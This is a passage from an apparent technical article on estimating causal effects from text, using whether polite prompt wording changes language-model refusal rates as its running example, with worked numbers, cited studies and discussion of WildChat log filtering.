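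To test the estimates, the researchers used them to rank unseen combinations of queries and prompts, and measured how well the ranking agreed with the actual scores. Their measure was Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. They compared the method with an ordinary predictive model trained on the same data, then compared the chosen prompts with those from other prompt optimizers on new queries.

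| Benchmark | Tau-b, predictive model | Tau-b, causal model | Accuracy, best rival | Accuracy, Causal Prompt Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.044 | 0.061 | 89.33% | 90.00% |
| VisEval | 0.098 | 0.128 | 53.25% | 54.75% |
| DABench | 0.135 | 0.151 | 62.33% | 65.33% |

The causal model ranked better on all three benchmarks, but neither model ranked well. Ignoring ties, a model with a tau-b of 0.061 orders about 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy lead on MATH was two problems out of 300. On the hardest MATH problems, the full method scored 82% and the version with the predictive model scored 80%, also a difference of two problems. The clearest lead was on the hardest DABench tasks, at 50% against 42% for the best rival, but there were only 30 of those tasks.

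These experiments also could not test whether the method removes confounding. The researchers ran every prompt on every query, so no prompt had an easier set of queries than another, and a prompt's average score was already a fair measure of its effect. The better rankings probably have another cause. Subtracting the difficulty of each query removes noise from the scores, and the causal model's simpler form may make it less likely to fit chance patterns. Researchers could test for confounding directly by deleting answers from the full set until some prompts had been tried mostly on easy queries, then checking which model recovers the original ranking.

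Accuracy on VisEval varied from 46.75% to 54.75% with the number of values kept from the embeddings. Overfitting seems a more likely explanation than the paper's suggestion that keeping too many values destroyed overlap. Every query had been tried with every prompt, so overlap held no matter how detailed the description of the queries was.

An operator also cannot learn from this method which property of a prompt matters, because its treatments are combinations of embedding values. GPT-4o rated the VisEval prompts on seven readable patterns, such as how strict their constraints were. The paper describes the leading embedding component as strongly correlated with strictness, but the correlation was 0.179, so strictness explains only about 3% of the component's variation.

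### What an omitted feature could do

None of these estimators can detect a confounder that the analyst left out, but the analyst can work out how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the bias from an omitted feature is exactly

bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × σν.

The data determine σν, which combines the prediction error σ and the overlap term ν introduced earlier. The other three terms depend on the omitted feature U:

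- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the behaviour that U would explain.
- C_D² measures how much better U would predict the property. For the average effect of a yes-or-no property, it is the relative increase in the average of 1/(e(1 − e)) when U is added to the propensity score.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors that omitting U causes in the outcome model and in the weights. It lies between −1 and 1.

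The analyst usually doesn't know ρ and assumes the worst case, ρ = 1. The formula then becomes the bound that Lin and colleagues use for text, so the true effect lies within σν × C_Y × C_D of the estimate, apart from sampling error. They define the robustness value as the estimate's absolute size divided by σν, which is how large C_Y × C_D can get before the estimate might have the wrong sign.

Suppose the estimate is 0.10, an increase of 10 percentage points, and σν is 0.5. The robustness value is 0.2, so an omitted feature cannot reverse the sign unless C_Y × C_D exceeds 0.2. A feature would reach that limit if it explained 20% of the remaining variation in refusals and C_D² were also 0.2. An analyst who doesn't want to assume how much of that variation the feature explains can set C_Y to 1, its highest possible value. A reversal is then ruled out only if C_D² is at most 0.04.

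We can check the formula on the no-effect log by pretending that nobody recorded sensitivity. The unadjusted estimate is 0.1267 and σν is 0.588, so the robustness value is 0.215. Sensitivity explains 23% of the remaining variation in refusals, and C_D² is 0.21, so C_Y × C_D is 0.223. This is just above the robustness value, so a feature as strong as sensitivity could account for the whole estimate, as sensitivity does in this log. The actual bias is 12.7 points, slightly below the bound of 13.1, because ρ is 0.97.

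*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which describes a use of the formula at the travel company Booking.com, reports the second term on a different scale, as the share of the variation in the full weights that comes from the omitted feature. For sensitivity, that share is 18%.

An older approach uses the largest factor by which the omitted feature could change the odds of the property for any single prompt. In the log, the odds of polite wording are 4 to 1 among sensitive requests and 2 to 3 overall, so the factor is 6. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that limiting this factor is a stronger assumption than the bound needs, because the bias of an average effect depends only on averages. They also show how large C_D² could be for a given factor. Here the limit is 1.17, more than five times the true value of 0.21, so an analyst who relied only on this factor would greatly overstate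 the possible bias.

To ground their guesses about C_Y and C_D, analysts commonly leave out a recorded feature, such as the topic, and compute how much explanatory power is lost. They can then ask whether an unrecorded feature could plausibly matter more than the topic. This gives a sense of scale but no guarantee, since the unrecorded feature may matter most.

### Experiments with reviews and weight-loss drugs

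Lin and colleagues tested their estimator and the robustness value on two datasets. The first consisted of Amazon reviews, in five folds of 1,000. They described each review by whether it contained words from each of ten categories, such as words about the home or "netspeak" (the informal language of online chat). They generated the number of "helpful" votes artificially from those ten categories and random noise, so they knew each category's true effect. To estimate a category's effect, they adjusted for between two and nine of the others.

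Adjusting for more categories generally brought the estimates closer to the truth, although going from two to about five made little or no improvement. With more categories, the outcome predictions also improved and the robustness value rose, but overlap got worse. This was an easy test because all the categories that determined the votes were available for adjustment.

In a harder version, the votes depended nonlinearly on the categories. For netspeak, the robustness value stayed about the same up to six categories, then fell sharply just as the estimate began to move away from the truth. The categories added after the sixth did influence the votes, so omitting them would normally be a mistake. But together they predicted netspeak so well that the loss of overlap outweighed the benefit of including them. The confidence intervals still contained the true effect, so this result is more an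 illustration than firm evidence that an analyst can use the robustness value to decide when to stop adding features.

The second dataset, split into five folds of 1,012, contained Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their starting weight. A clinical trial comparing the drugs provided the true effect. Lin and colleagues tried 11 summaries of the posts, including word-category counts, embeddings from four language models and seven health-related facts that GPT-3.5 extracted.

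All 11 confidence intervals contained the true effect, but they also contained zero, so the study does not establish that the method would have found the better drug. Most of the estimates had the same sign as the trial result. The closest estimate came from SenteCon-Empath, which combines word categories with a language model's embeddings. SenteCon-Empath and the GPT-3.5 facts had the two highest robustness values, though the GPT-3.5 facts gave a more conservative estimate. Compressing two of the embeddings to 200 numbers moved their estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it. For some summaries, the estimate of ν² was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues attribute this to noise, but those summaries still have no meaningful robustness value.

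They then removed information from the SenteCon-Empath summary to see how much an omission could matter. Leaving out the categories for movement, science, exercise or healing had little effect. Masking drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" reduced explanatory power much more, but even an omission that strong could not have reversed the sign of the estimate. However, this calculation treats the estimate as exact, and the estimate's confidence interval already included both positive and negative values.

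The comparison with the trial is also inexact. The trial enrolled patients with type 2 diabetes and gave them fixed doses, while the posts came from weight-loss communities. People wrote the posts after taking the drug, so the text used for adjustment could contain consequences of the treatment, including the weight loss itself. The opening message of a conversation in a prompt log avoids this last problem.

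### CausaLM and representations that forget a concept

Another approach leaves the text as it is and changes how the model represents it. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) studies how a concept in a text, such as its adjectives or the gender of the person described, affects a classifier's output. The direct method is to compare each text with a version that lacks the concept. At the time, Feder, Oved and colleagues considered generating such versions automatically to be intractable in most cases, so they trained a model to produce the representation that such a version would have.

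The researchers used BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a text into numbers, called a representation, for a classifier to use. They continued training a copy of BERT on its original tasks, which are predicting hidden words and whether one sentence follows another. They also added two tasks. One penalised the copy if the concept under study could still be predicted from its representation, and the other rewarded it for keeping a control concept, a possible confounder they had chosen in advance. They then ran the classifier on the same texts with the original and altered representations and compared the predicted probabilities.

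CausaLM's main example tests whether adjectives influence a model that classifies the sentiment of political articles. Writers use different adjectives for different politicians, so removing information about adjectives from the model may also remove information about who the article is about. The measured effect would then include the effect of the politician. The control task is meant to prevent this, which makes CausaLM more selective than erasing every trace of a concept. According to the paper, an earlier erasure method without such controls tended to overestimate effects.

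To obtain true effects for comparison, the researchers built datasets that paired some texts with edited versions. They deleted every adjective from 10,000 product and film reviews, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table".

Their measure sums the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities. If the probabilities of three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.6. An operator who applied this to politeness would learn how much it matters, but not whether it raises or lowers refusals. Chance differences between the two trained models would also count towards the effect.

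CausaLM requires a causal diagram that shows which concepts to control, labels for those concepts and for the one under study, and access to the model's weights to train it further. Companies that offer a model only through an online service usually don't give customers the weights or let them add such a training task. An operator could attempt the training on an open model, but this would be expensive if the model is large and might change other behaviour as well. The operator would then have to show that a difference in refusals came from removing the model's information about politeness and not from other effects of the training. Operators can still send reworded prompts to a closed model, and language models can now write the edited versions that CausaLM was designed to do without.

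## Finding candidate properties and labelling them

The estimators described so far need a property, such as politeness, and a label for every prompt. But an operator who notices an unexpected rise in refusals may not know which property to examine. Someone has to propose candidate properties and then decide which of the 10,000 prompts have each one. Mistakes in either step can bias an estimate, even if the analyst adjusts for every confounder.

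### Searching a log for candidates

Fong and Grimmer's study of political biographies was an early automated search. According to *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they took 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of congressional candidates, randomly assigned up to four to each of 1,886 people, and asked each person to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt towards the candidates. They then used a statistical model to look for topics in the biographies that helped explain the ratings. One of these topics, military experience, was associated with significantly warmer ratings.

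The model can give a text any combination of yes-or-no features. Ordinary topic models divide a text among topics in shares that add up to 100%, so one topic's share can't grow unless another's shrinks. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* points out that this makes the effect of a single topic hard to define. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) searches for groups of similar phrases instead of topics or single words.

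A language model can also propose properties in plain words. HypoGeniC prompts a model to propose what distinguishes some labelled examples, scores the proposals, and prompts for new ones based on the examples that the current proposals get wrong. For the refusal log, the model might propose "mentions a medication". The model can consider only a few examples at a time, and scoring a proposal requires a separate judgement on every text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a search of 200,000 restaurant reviews would cost more than $500 and take 78 hours.

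Their own method, HypotheSAEs, would need about $1 and 20 minutes. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each text with a few active features from a large set and learns to reconstruct the original numbers from those few. Because each text can use only a few features, a single feature often corresponds to an idea that people can name. The method has three steps:

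1. Turn each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and train an autoencoder with roughly a thousand features on the embeddings. This step ignores the behaviour.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the behaviour from the features and drops all but a chosen number of them, such as 20.
3. Show GPT-4o texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that activate it weakly, and ask for a concept that only the first group contains. Repeat this to get three names, and keep the one that best predicts which texts activate the feature.

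Movva and colleagues tried this on news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, with 20 hypotheses for each. On texts that the search had not used, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were significant predictors, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods.

Feldman and colleagues use autoencoders to extract features from a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They start with texts in two classes, such as civil and uncivil comments at council meetings. They keep the features whose average activation differs most between the classes, then rank them by how consistently they matter in a series of regressions. They then read a published description of each top-ranked feature and choose by hand which ones to study.

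Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that autoencoders are most useful for this kind of search. Other methods may be better at acting on a concept that researchers already have in mind, but are less suited to listing concepts nobody has thought of. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses them on data from language models to form hypotheses about the models' behaviour, which is close to the operator's task. However, the list of candidates depends partly on chance. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders trained with different random seeds often learn different features, so an operator can't rule out a property just because one search missed it.

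### The searches return correlates

Movva and colleagues use the separation score, the absolute value of the naive estimate, to measure how well a property predicts the behaviour. In the no-effect log, politeness scores 12.7 points, so a search would probably return it. In the version where politeness prevents four in five refusals of sensitive requests, it scores 0.1 points, so a search would probably miss it. Searching by correlation can therefore miss real causes as well as suggest false ones.

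One hypothesis about Congress linked the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" to Republicans. Speeches from 2005 to 2007 that contained the phrase were 30 percentage points more likely to come from Republicans. Republicans held the majority in both chambers at the time, and the majority party manages the day's business, so the phrase probably reflects that role. The correlation held up on new speeches, which shows only that it was not a fluke of the first sample.

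Random assignment of whole texts doesn't solve the problem either. Fong and Grimmer randomly assigned biographies, but candidates with military experience may also differ in age or occupation. To interpret the result as an effect of military experience, they have to assume that anything else in the biographies that affects the ratings is unrelated to the features they found. Feldman and colleagues call their selected features predictive and leave the researcher to decide which are sensible causal hypotheses.

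An analyst can adjust for some covariates while searching for candidate properties. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, cite an earlier finding that mentions of national parks predict a politician's party. Public land is unevenly distributed across states, so mentions of the parks reflect where politicians come from more than what their parties believe. One of their methods subtracts the average of each group, such as a state or policy area, from both the features and the outcome before selecting features. It also gives rare groups more weight.

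They tested this on summaries of bills in which they had planted known differences. When the relevant group was rare, the method scored 0.53 out of 1 for recovering the differences, while an ordinary search scored 0.23. The method assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. When the researchers reversed the direction between two periods, only their second method, which estimates separate coefficients for each group, recovered the differences. An operator who searched the no-effect log this way, with sensitivity as the grouping, would no longer find politeness. But this works only for confounders the operator has already thought of and recorded.

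### Why search and estimation need separate data

If an operator tests 1,000 properties unrelated to refusal at the usual 5% level, about 50 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% here and keeps the chance of even one false pass at 5% or less. Movva and colleagues use this correction for their 20 hypotheses per dataset.

The estimates that pass are also too large. If a property occurs in half of the 10,000 prompts and the overall refusal rate is 9.6%, an estimate must reach about 1.2 percentage points to pass at the 5% level. An irrelevant property that passes will appear to change the refusal rate by at least that much, and the largest of 1,000 such estimates will typically be about 2 points. Estimates of real effects are inflated too, since a property with a true effect of 0.5 points passes only if chance pushes its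 estimate to more than double that.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* addresses this problem by splitting the data at random. The analyst searches one half freely, fixes the list of properties and the labelling rule, and then uses the other half once to estimate the effects. If 50 irrelevant properties passed in the first half, we would expect only two or three to pass again at the 5% level, and the new estimates would be centred on zero. The analyst still has to correct for multiple testing, but for 50 tests instead of 1,000.

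Separate data are necessary even when there is only one property, because an operator can also fit the labelling rule to the outcomes. An operator who reads prompts alongside their responses might decide that "would you mind" counts as polite but "I'd be grateful" doesn't, and those decisions may happen to put more of the refused prompts in one group. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* adds that this makes the definition of the effect unstable. If other prompts in the log had received different responses, the rule would have been different, and the same prompt might have changed from polite to plain. Its Y(1) and Y(0) therefore depend on the responses to other prompts. Fixing the rule before opening the second half of the data prevents this.

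The paper splits the data equally by default. A larger first part allows a more complicated rule but makes the estimates from the second part less precise. No earlier step, including preparing the text, should use the second part. When splitting a prompt log, the operator should also keep copies of the same prompt, and preferably all prompts from the same user, in the same part. Movva and colleagues took a similar precaution with headlines that appeared in several experiments.

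Some analysts recover the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates, as *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) does. This works when the property is fixed and only the adjustment models are learned from the data. If each half yields its own list of properties, the two estimates may be for different properties. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) avoids the split by using autoencoder features trained on a different collection of texts. The outcomes can't influence how those features are defined, but the analyst still has to correct for testing many features.

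None of this addresses confounding. In the no-effect log, the 12.7-point gap between polite and plain prompts would appear in both halves.

### From a feature to a label

A feature's name only approximates what the feature detects. For example, an autoencoder feature might respond to "please" at the start of a request, while the language model used for labelling names it "is polite". *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* warns that researchers are often tempted to choose a label more general than what they measured, because it makes the result more interesting.

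Movva and colleagues limit how far a feature's separation score can differ from the score of the property it is named after. If the feature and the property are both fairly rare, the scores differ by little more than 1 minus the lower of two rates: the share of texts activating the feature that have the property, and the share of texts with the property that activate the feature. Suppose a feature has a score of 30 points, each rate is at least 90%, and the feature and the property each occur in 5% of prompts. The property's score is then at least 19.5 points. This limit applies to the raw correlation, not to the causal effect. It also assumes that the named property is labelled correctly. In practice, the labels come from a word list, a classifier or another language model.

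### Errors in the confounder

Adjusting for a confounder with inaccurate labels, such as the automatic flag for sensitive requests, leaves part of the bias in place. In the no-effect log, where the unadjusted gap is 12.7 points, suppose the sensitivity labels are 80% accurate for both sensitive and ordinary requests, and the errors are unrelated to wording and refusal. Of the 1,600 polite sensitive prompts, 1,280 are labelled correctly and 320 are labelled ordinary. Of the 2,400 polite ordinary prompts, 480 are labelled sensitive. The group of polite prompts labelled sensitive therefore contains 1,760 prompts. With refusal rates of 40% for sensitive prompts and 2% for ordinary ones, the expected number of refusals in this group is 0.4 × 1,280 + 0.02 × 480 = 521.6. The same method gives the sizes and expected refusals of the other groups.

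| Label | Polite prompts | Refused | Plain prompts | Refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,760 | 29.6% | 1,440 | 10.4% | 19.2 points |
| Ordinary | 2,240 | 7.4% | 4,560 | 2.7% | 4.8 points |

The first label applies to 32% of the log and the second to 68%, so the adjusted gap is 0.32 × 19.2 + 0.68 × 4.8 = 9.4 points. Adjustment removes only about a quarter of the false effect because the comparison is still confounded. In the group labelled sensitive, 73% of the polite prompts are actually sensitive, compared with only 22% of the plain ones. Even labels with 95% accuracy would leave a gap of 4 points.

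Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how much bias will remain. A labeller that called every request ordinary would be right 80% of the time in this log, but adjusting for its labels would remove none of the gap.

### Errors in the property and the behaviour

Errors in labelling the property affect the estimate differently. Suppose the operator knows the true sensitivity of each request, but the politeness labels are 80% accurate, with errors unrelated to sensitivity and refusal. In the no-effect log, the estimate is still zero, because equally sensitive polite and plain prompts have the same refusal rate, so mislabelling some of them doesn't create a difference. In the real-effect log, the estimate shrinks towards zero.

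Pryzant and colleagues prove that, for each set of confounders, such errors multiply the effect by

1 − ε₀ − ε₁,

where ε₀ is the share of prompts labelled polite that are really plain, and ε₁ is the share labelled plain that are really polite. Among sensitive requests, ε₀ is 6% and ε₁ is 50%, so the effect shrinks from −10 points to −4.4. Among ordinary requests, it shrinks from −1 point to −0.5. The estimated average is −1.3 points instead of −2.8.

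The estimate keeps the right sign if the labels are better than chance, the effect has the same direction for all texts, and the analyst adjusts for the confounders. The second condition matters because the shrinkage differs between groups. If politeness lowered refusals of sensitive requests by 10 points but raised refusals of ordinary requests by 2.3 points, the true average effect would be −0.2 points, but the estimate would be +0.1.

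Errors that depend on the behaviour are more dangerous, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose the operator shows a language model each prompt together with its response and asks it to label both. In the no-effect log, the model labels every answered prompt correctly but labels one in five of the refused polite prompts as plain. Only 1.4% of the politeness labels are wrong, but even with perfect adjustment for sensitivity, the estimated effect of politeness is −4.4 points, because the errors move refused prompts from the polite group to the plain one. Politeness labels that were 80% accurate, with errors unrelated to the behaviour, would have given the correct estimate of zero.

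Hiding the response from the labeller prevents this error. But labelling errors may still be correlated with refusals if the labeller is also the model under study, since it may refuse the same requests that it wrongly considers sensitive. Errors in the refusal labels can also bias the estimate. If a model declines polite requests more gently, and the labeller misses some of those refusals, politeness will appear to reduce refusals even if it has no effect.

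### Correcting for known error rates

Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, use a classifier's error rates to reconstruct the true counts. Let a be the share of polite prompts that the classifier misses and b the share of plain prompts that it wrongly labels polite. Within each combination of confounder and behaviour,

true polite count = (labelled polite count − b × total) / (1 − a − b).

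In the real-effect log, the model refuses 640 sensitive prompts, of which 480 are polite. The classifier, which is 80% accurate, labels 416 of the 640 as polite, and the formula gives (416 − 0.2 × 640) / 0.6 = 480. Repeating this for the answered prompts recovers the true effect of −10 points. Because a and b can differ between refused and answered prompts, the method can in principle correct errors that depend on the behaviour.

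However, the analyst has to estimate a and b from a limited set of texts with known labels. If the operator set both at 25% instead of 20%, the estimated effect on sensitive requests would be −15.9 points. Wood-Doughty and colleagues found that corrected estimates fluctuated enormously in simulated data and in Yelp reviews, where they treated a positive rating as the property and a "useful" vote as the behaviour. In the simulated data, where the classifier was almost perfect, ignoring its errors worked better than correcting for them.

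Their other approach did better. It treats the true label as missing for some of the texts, predicts the missing labels from the text, the confounder and the behaviour, and averages the results over 20 sets of plausible labels. The approach assumes that, given the recorded information, whether a label is missing doesn't depend on its true value. An operator can satisfy this by choosing the prompts for hand labelling at random. Leaving the behaviour out of the prediction made the estimates worse on the Yelp data. This is consistent with the advice to hide responses from a labeller, because the approach estimates the relation between the property and the behaviour from the hand labels.

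### TextCause

Pryzant and colleagues designed their estimator, TextCause, to work without the error rates. It starts with labels from a word list, assuming that the texts the list marks usually have the property but that many unmarked texts have it too. It trains a classifier to predict these labels from the whole text, then marks any unmarked text with a predicted probability above one half, without removing any existing marks. A second model, based on DistilBERT, adjusts for the rest of the text by predicting the outcome with and without the property.

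They tested it on 17,000 Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks. The property was whether a review was positive. The table shows the average distance from the true effect over eight settings, where the true effect ranged from about 8 to 19 percentage points.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.58 points |
| Word list, adjusting for product type only | 4.43 points |
| TextCause | 0.37 points |
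| Correction with the true error rates | 0.13 points |

The last row shows that Wood-Doughty and colleagues' approach works well when given the exact error rates, which an operator rarely has. TextCause did nearly as well without them. Pryzant and colleagues say that the methods that adjust for text always underestimated the effect, as their theorem predicts, but TextCause slightly overestimated it in all four settings with strong confounding.

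TextCause did worse in a deliberately difficult case. The true effect was −15.0 points, but the word list gave +6.3 and TextCause gave +0.5, so an analyst using TextCause would have concluded that there was no effect. In another test, the simpler methods could beat TextCause when the original labels were less than 90% accurate, and every method's estimates got worse quickly when accuracy fell below 80%.

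In the consumer complaints data, changing the labels affected the estimated effect of politeness as much as changing the adjustment did. When Pryzant and colleagues adjusted only for the product and company, politeness appeared to raise the chance of a timely response by 4.0 percentage points. Relabelling the complaints with the classifier raised that estimate to 9.6 points. They discarded complaints whose politeness scores fell in the middle half, so the estimates compare clearly polite complaints with clearly impolite ones.

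### Checking a language model's labels by hand

Language models now often do the labelling as well as the searching. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) proposes a procedure for randomised trials in which a treatment may change what people write. A language model suggests how the two groups of texts differ, and researchers test these suggestions on data that the model did not see. The procedure also requires human labels to support any claim about what the difference is, because the model's description may not match the texts. An operator who randomised the wording of prompts could use the same procedure to study the responses.

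An operator can correct a refusal rate measured from a log by having people label a random sample of the responses. Suppose a language model labels 15% of all responses to polite prompts as refusals. People check a random 500 of those responses and find that 12% are refusals, whereas the model labelled 14% of the same 500 as refusals. The operator subtracts the 2-point difference and reports 13%, then does the same for plain prompts. This method assumes that the people are right, but it doesn't require any assumption about why the model makes mistakes. If the people and the model disagree on 4% of the sample, the correction is uncertain by about 1.7 points either way, so detecting an effect of 1 or 2 points would require several thousand human labels.

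## What records of real conversations leave out

Adjusting for the whole text is sure to rule out unmeasured confounding only if the log contains the complete input, and real logs often omit part of it. A service may add instructions that the log doesn't record. The people who compile a dataset also choose which conversations to keep.

Many studies of natural prompts use WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. To collect it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) offered free access to two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. The dataset includes the time, the model version, the user's country, some browser details and a scrambled ("hashed") form of the address, which lets researchers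 link conversations from the same source. Before release, they removed personal details such as names, phone numbers and web links, so the published text can differ from what the model received.

### Inputs that may be missing

An unrecorded input that affects refusals is a confounder only if it is also associated with politeness among prompts with the same recorded confounders.

| Missing input | How it could affect refusals | When it would confound |
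|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | It may forbid some topics | Products have different instructions, and their users differ in politeness |
| Stored memory (notes from a user's past conversations) | A note that the user is a nurse may make the model readier to discuss drug doses | Nurses write more politely than other users |
| Earlier turns | An earlier message may have revealed a harmful purpose | Users change their tone during a conversation |
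| Tool results (search results, files) | A document may contain a warning | The service attaches documents mainly for customers who also write politely |
| Model version | Some versions refuse more often | Wording differs between versions |
| Personal details removed before release | The model may respond to a name or a link | Polite messages contain more names |

A system prompt that is the same for every conversation cannot confound the effect of politeness, though that effect might differ under other instructions. Tool results are often mediators rather than confounders. If the model runs a search after reading the prompt, the prompt's wording may change the search, and the search results may change the response. Leaving those results out does not bias the estimate of the wording's total effect.

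The model version can confound a comparison of polite and plain prompts. Suppose half of a 10,000-prompt log comes from an old version that refuses 12% of prompts and half from a new one that refuses 4%, whatever the wording. Users write 30% of their prompts politely with the old version and 50% with the new one. The refusal rate is then 7.0% for polite prompts and 8.7% for plain ones, so politeness appears to prevent refusals.

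WildChat provides some evidence for both links. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, and they attribute this mainly to an update of OpenAI's model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how WildChat users phrase their requests, separately from what they request. Users settled into habitual phrasing within a few conversations, but began to vary it again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The researchers say their data cannot establish causes. WildChat records the model version, so an analyst can compare prompts within each version. If a log doesn't record the version, the analyst can partly make up for this by using the dates of known updates.

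### How often earlier messages matter

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) treated single messages from WildChat as complete prompts. To check how often a prompt depended on the rest of its conversation, they read 100 conversations that contained at least one question about digital security or privacy. Of the 171 security or privacy prompts in these conversations, 10 (5.8%) depended on that context.

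They conclude that the resulting bias is probably small, which is reasonable for their purpose. They sent the prompts to five newer models themselves, so they knew what each model had received. They also wanted to exclude the influence of a model's earlier replies on the conversation.

The 5.8% figure is less reassuring for an analysis of logged responses. Kim and colleagues had already excluded messages that were too vague to interpret, and a message such as "how do I do that?" is vague because it depends on what came before. Earlier messages can also change the response to a prompt that makes sense by itself. The model might answer a question about tracking a phone, but refuse if the user has just described an angry former partner.

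Even a small share of prompts that depend on earlier messages can matter when the effect under study is small. Suppose that 10% of the 4,000 polite prompts in the operator's log and 3% of the 6,000 plain ones depend on earlier messages, which is 5.8% of all prompts. If the earlier messages raise the refusal rate of these prompts by 30 percentage points, they raise the overall refusal rate for polite prompts by 2.1 points more than the rate for plain ones. That would hide most of a true effect of −2.8 points.

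An operator who still has the same model version can test whether the recorded text is complete by rerunning a sample of logged prompts, unchanged and with the same settings. If nothing is missing, the refusal rates should match those in the log, apart from chance variation. Suppose the log shows refusal rates of 17% for polite prompts and 5% for plain ones, while the reruns give 14% and 5%. The missing inputs then account for 3 points of the 12-point gap. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because missing inputs could raise refusals for some prompts and lower them for others. If the operator can't rerun the model, the sensitivity bounds described earlier show how strong a missing input's effect would have to be to change the conclusion.

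### Selection can create an association

A log can contain the full text of every conversation it keeps and still mislead if the reason for keeping a conversation is related to both the property and the behaviour. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, half of them sensitive. Half of the prompts of each kind are polite, so politeness and sensitivity are unrelated. The model refuses 40% of sensitive prompts and 2% of ordinary ones, whether or not they are polite. To save space, the service keeps only prompts that are impolite or sensitive.

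| Prompts | Received | Kept | Refused among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, sensitive | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Polite, ordinary | 2,500 | 0 | – |
| Impolite, sensitive | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Impolite, ordinary | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50 |

Among all the prompts received, the refusal rate is 21% for both polite and impolite prompts. Among those kept, it is 40% for polite prompts and 21% for impolite ones. Whether a prompt is kept is a collider, like the review file in the first causal diagram. Every polite prompt in the kept set was kept because it was sensitive.

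If the analyst has recorded sensitivity, adjusting for it removes the false effect among sensitive requests. Adjustment can't produce an estimate for ordinary requests, because none of those in the file are polite. It helps less when the selection depends on the behaviour itself.

### Filters in published studies

Researchers who use WildChat nearly always remove part of it, usually to suit their own research questions. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how often conversations go wrong without the user showing any sign of it. They excluded conversations in which the model refused immediately, mostly because of invalid input, since these contained no real exchange to analyse. They also excluded conversations that WildChat's metadata marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. In 79% of the failures among the remaining conversations, the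 user gave no overt sign of a problem.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) wanted to follow individual users over time in a later, larger release of WildChat. They removed 3,099 hashed addresses that had suspiciously many conversations, countries, states or languages, because several people probably shared each one. These were 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. They also left out conversations from September 2024 onwards, when programs were sending large numbers of prompts built from identical templates.

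| Study | What it removed | What the remaining data cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Potts and Sudhof | Immediate refusals; adversarial, explicit and unclassifiable conversations | Which properties make a model refuse immediately, or help a user get past its safeguards |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Addresses that several people probably shared; later conversations | How models respond to the heaviest users, to people on large shared networks, or to templated prompts |
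| Kim and colleagues | Conversations flagged as toxic; other languages; prompts over 7,000 characters; known jailbreak openings | Why models refuse toxic requests, or how language and extreme length affect responses |

None of these studies was designed to answer the questions in the last column. Problems arise when someone reuses a filtered dataset for a different purpose.

Filtering out refusals can also distort findings about other behaviours. Suppose an analyst removes all refusals and then asks whether politeness causes factual errors. Of every 100 sensitive requests, the model refuses 30 however they are worded, and another 10 only if the wording is plain. Those 10 are difficult, and the model makes an error in 5 of them when it answers. It makes an error in 6 of the other 60, whatever the wording. After the filter, the error rate is 11 out of 70 (15.7%) for polite prompts and 6 out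 of 60 (10%) for plain ones. Politeness never turns a correct answer into an error here, but it seems to raise the error rate by 5.7 points because the model answers more of the difficult requests when they are polite.

Filters for toxic content can have a similar effect if they take the model's replies into account. Such a filter would keep an offensive request that the model refused, and remove the same request if the model complied.

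WildChat also reflects who chose to use it. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that it over-represents highly active, proficient users. The average effect could therefore differ among more typical users, although this doesn't by itself bias an estimate for the prompts in WildChat.

### When the model's reply changes the next message

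About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. After the first turn, the model's earlier replies may affect how polite the user's messages are.

The next example uses only two-turn conversations about equally sensitive requests. Users open politely or plainly at random. The model refuses the first message in 30% of conversations that open politely and 40% of those that open plainly. Refusing the first message raises the model's chance of refusing the second from 10% to 50%, however the second is worded. Users word the second message politely 60% of the time after a refusal and 20% of the time after an answer.

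The operator wants to know how second refusals would change if both messages were polite instead of plain.

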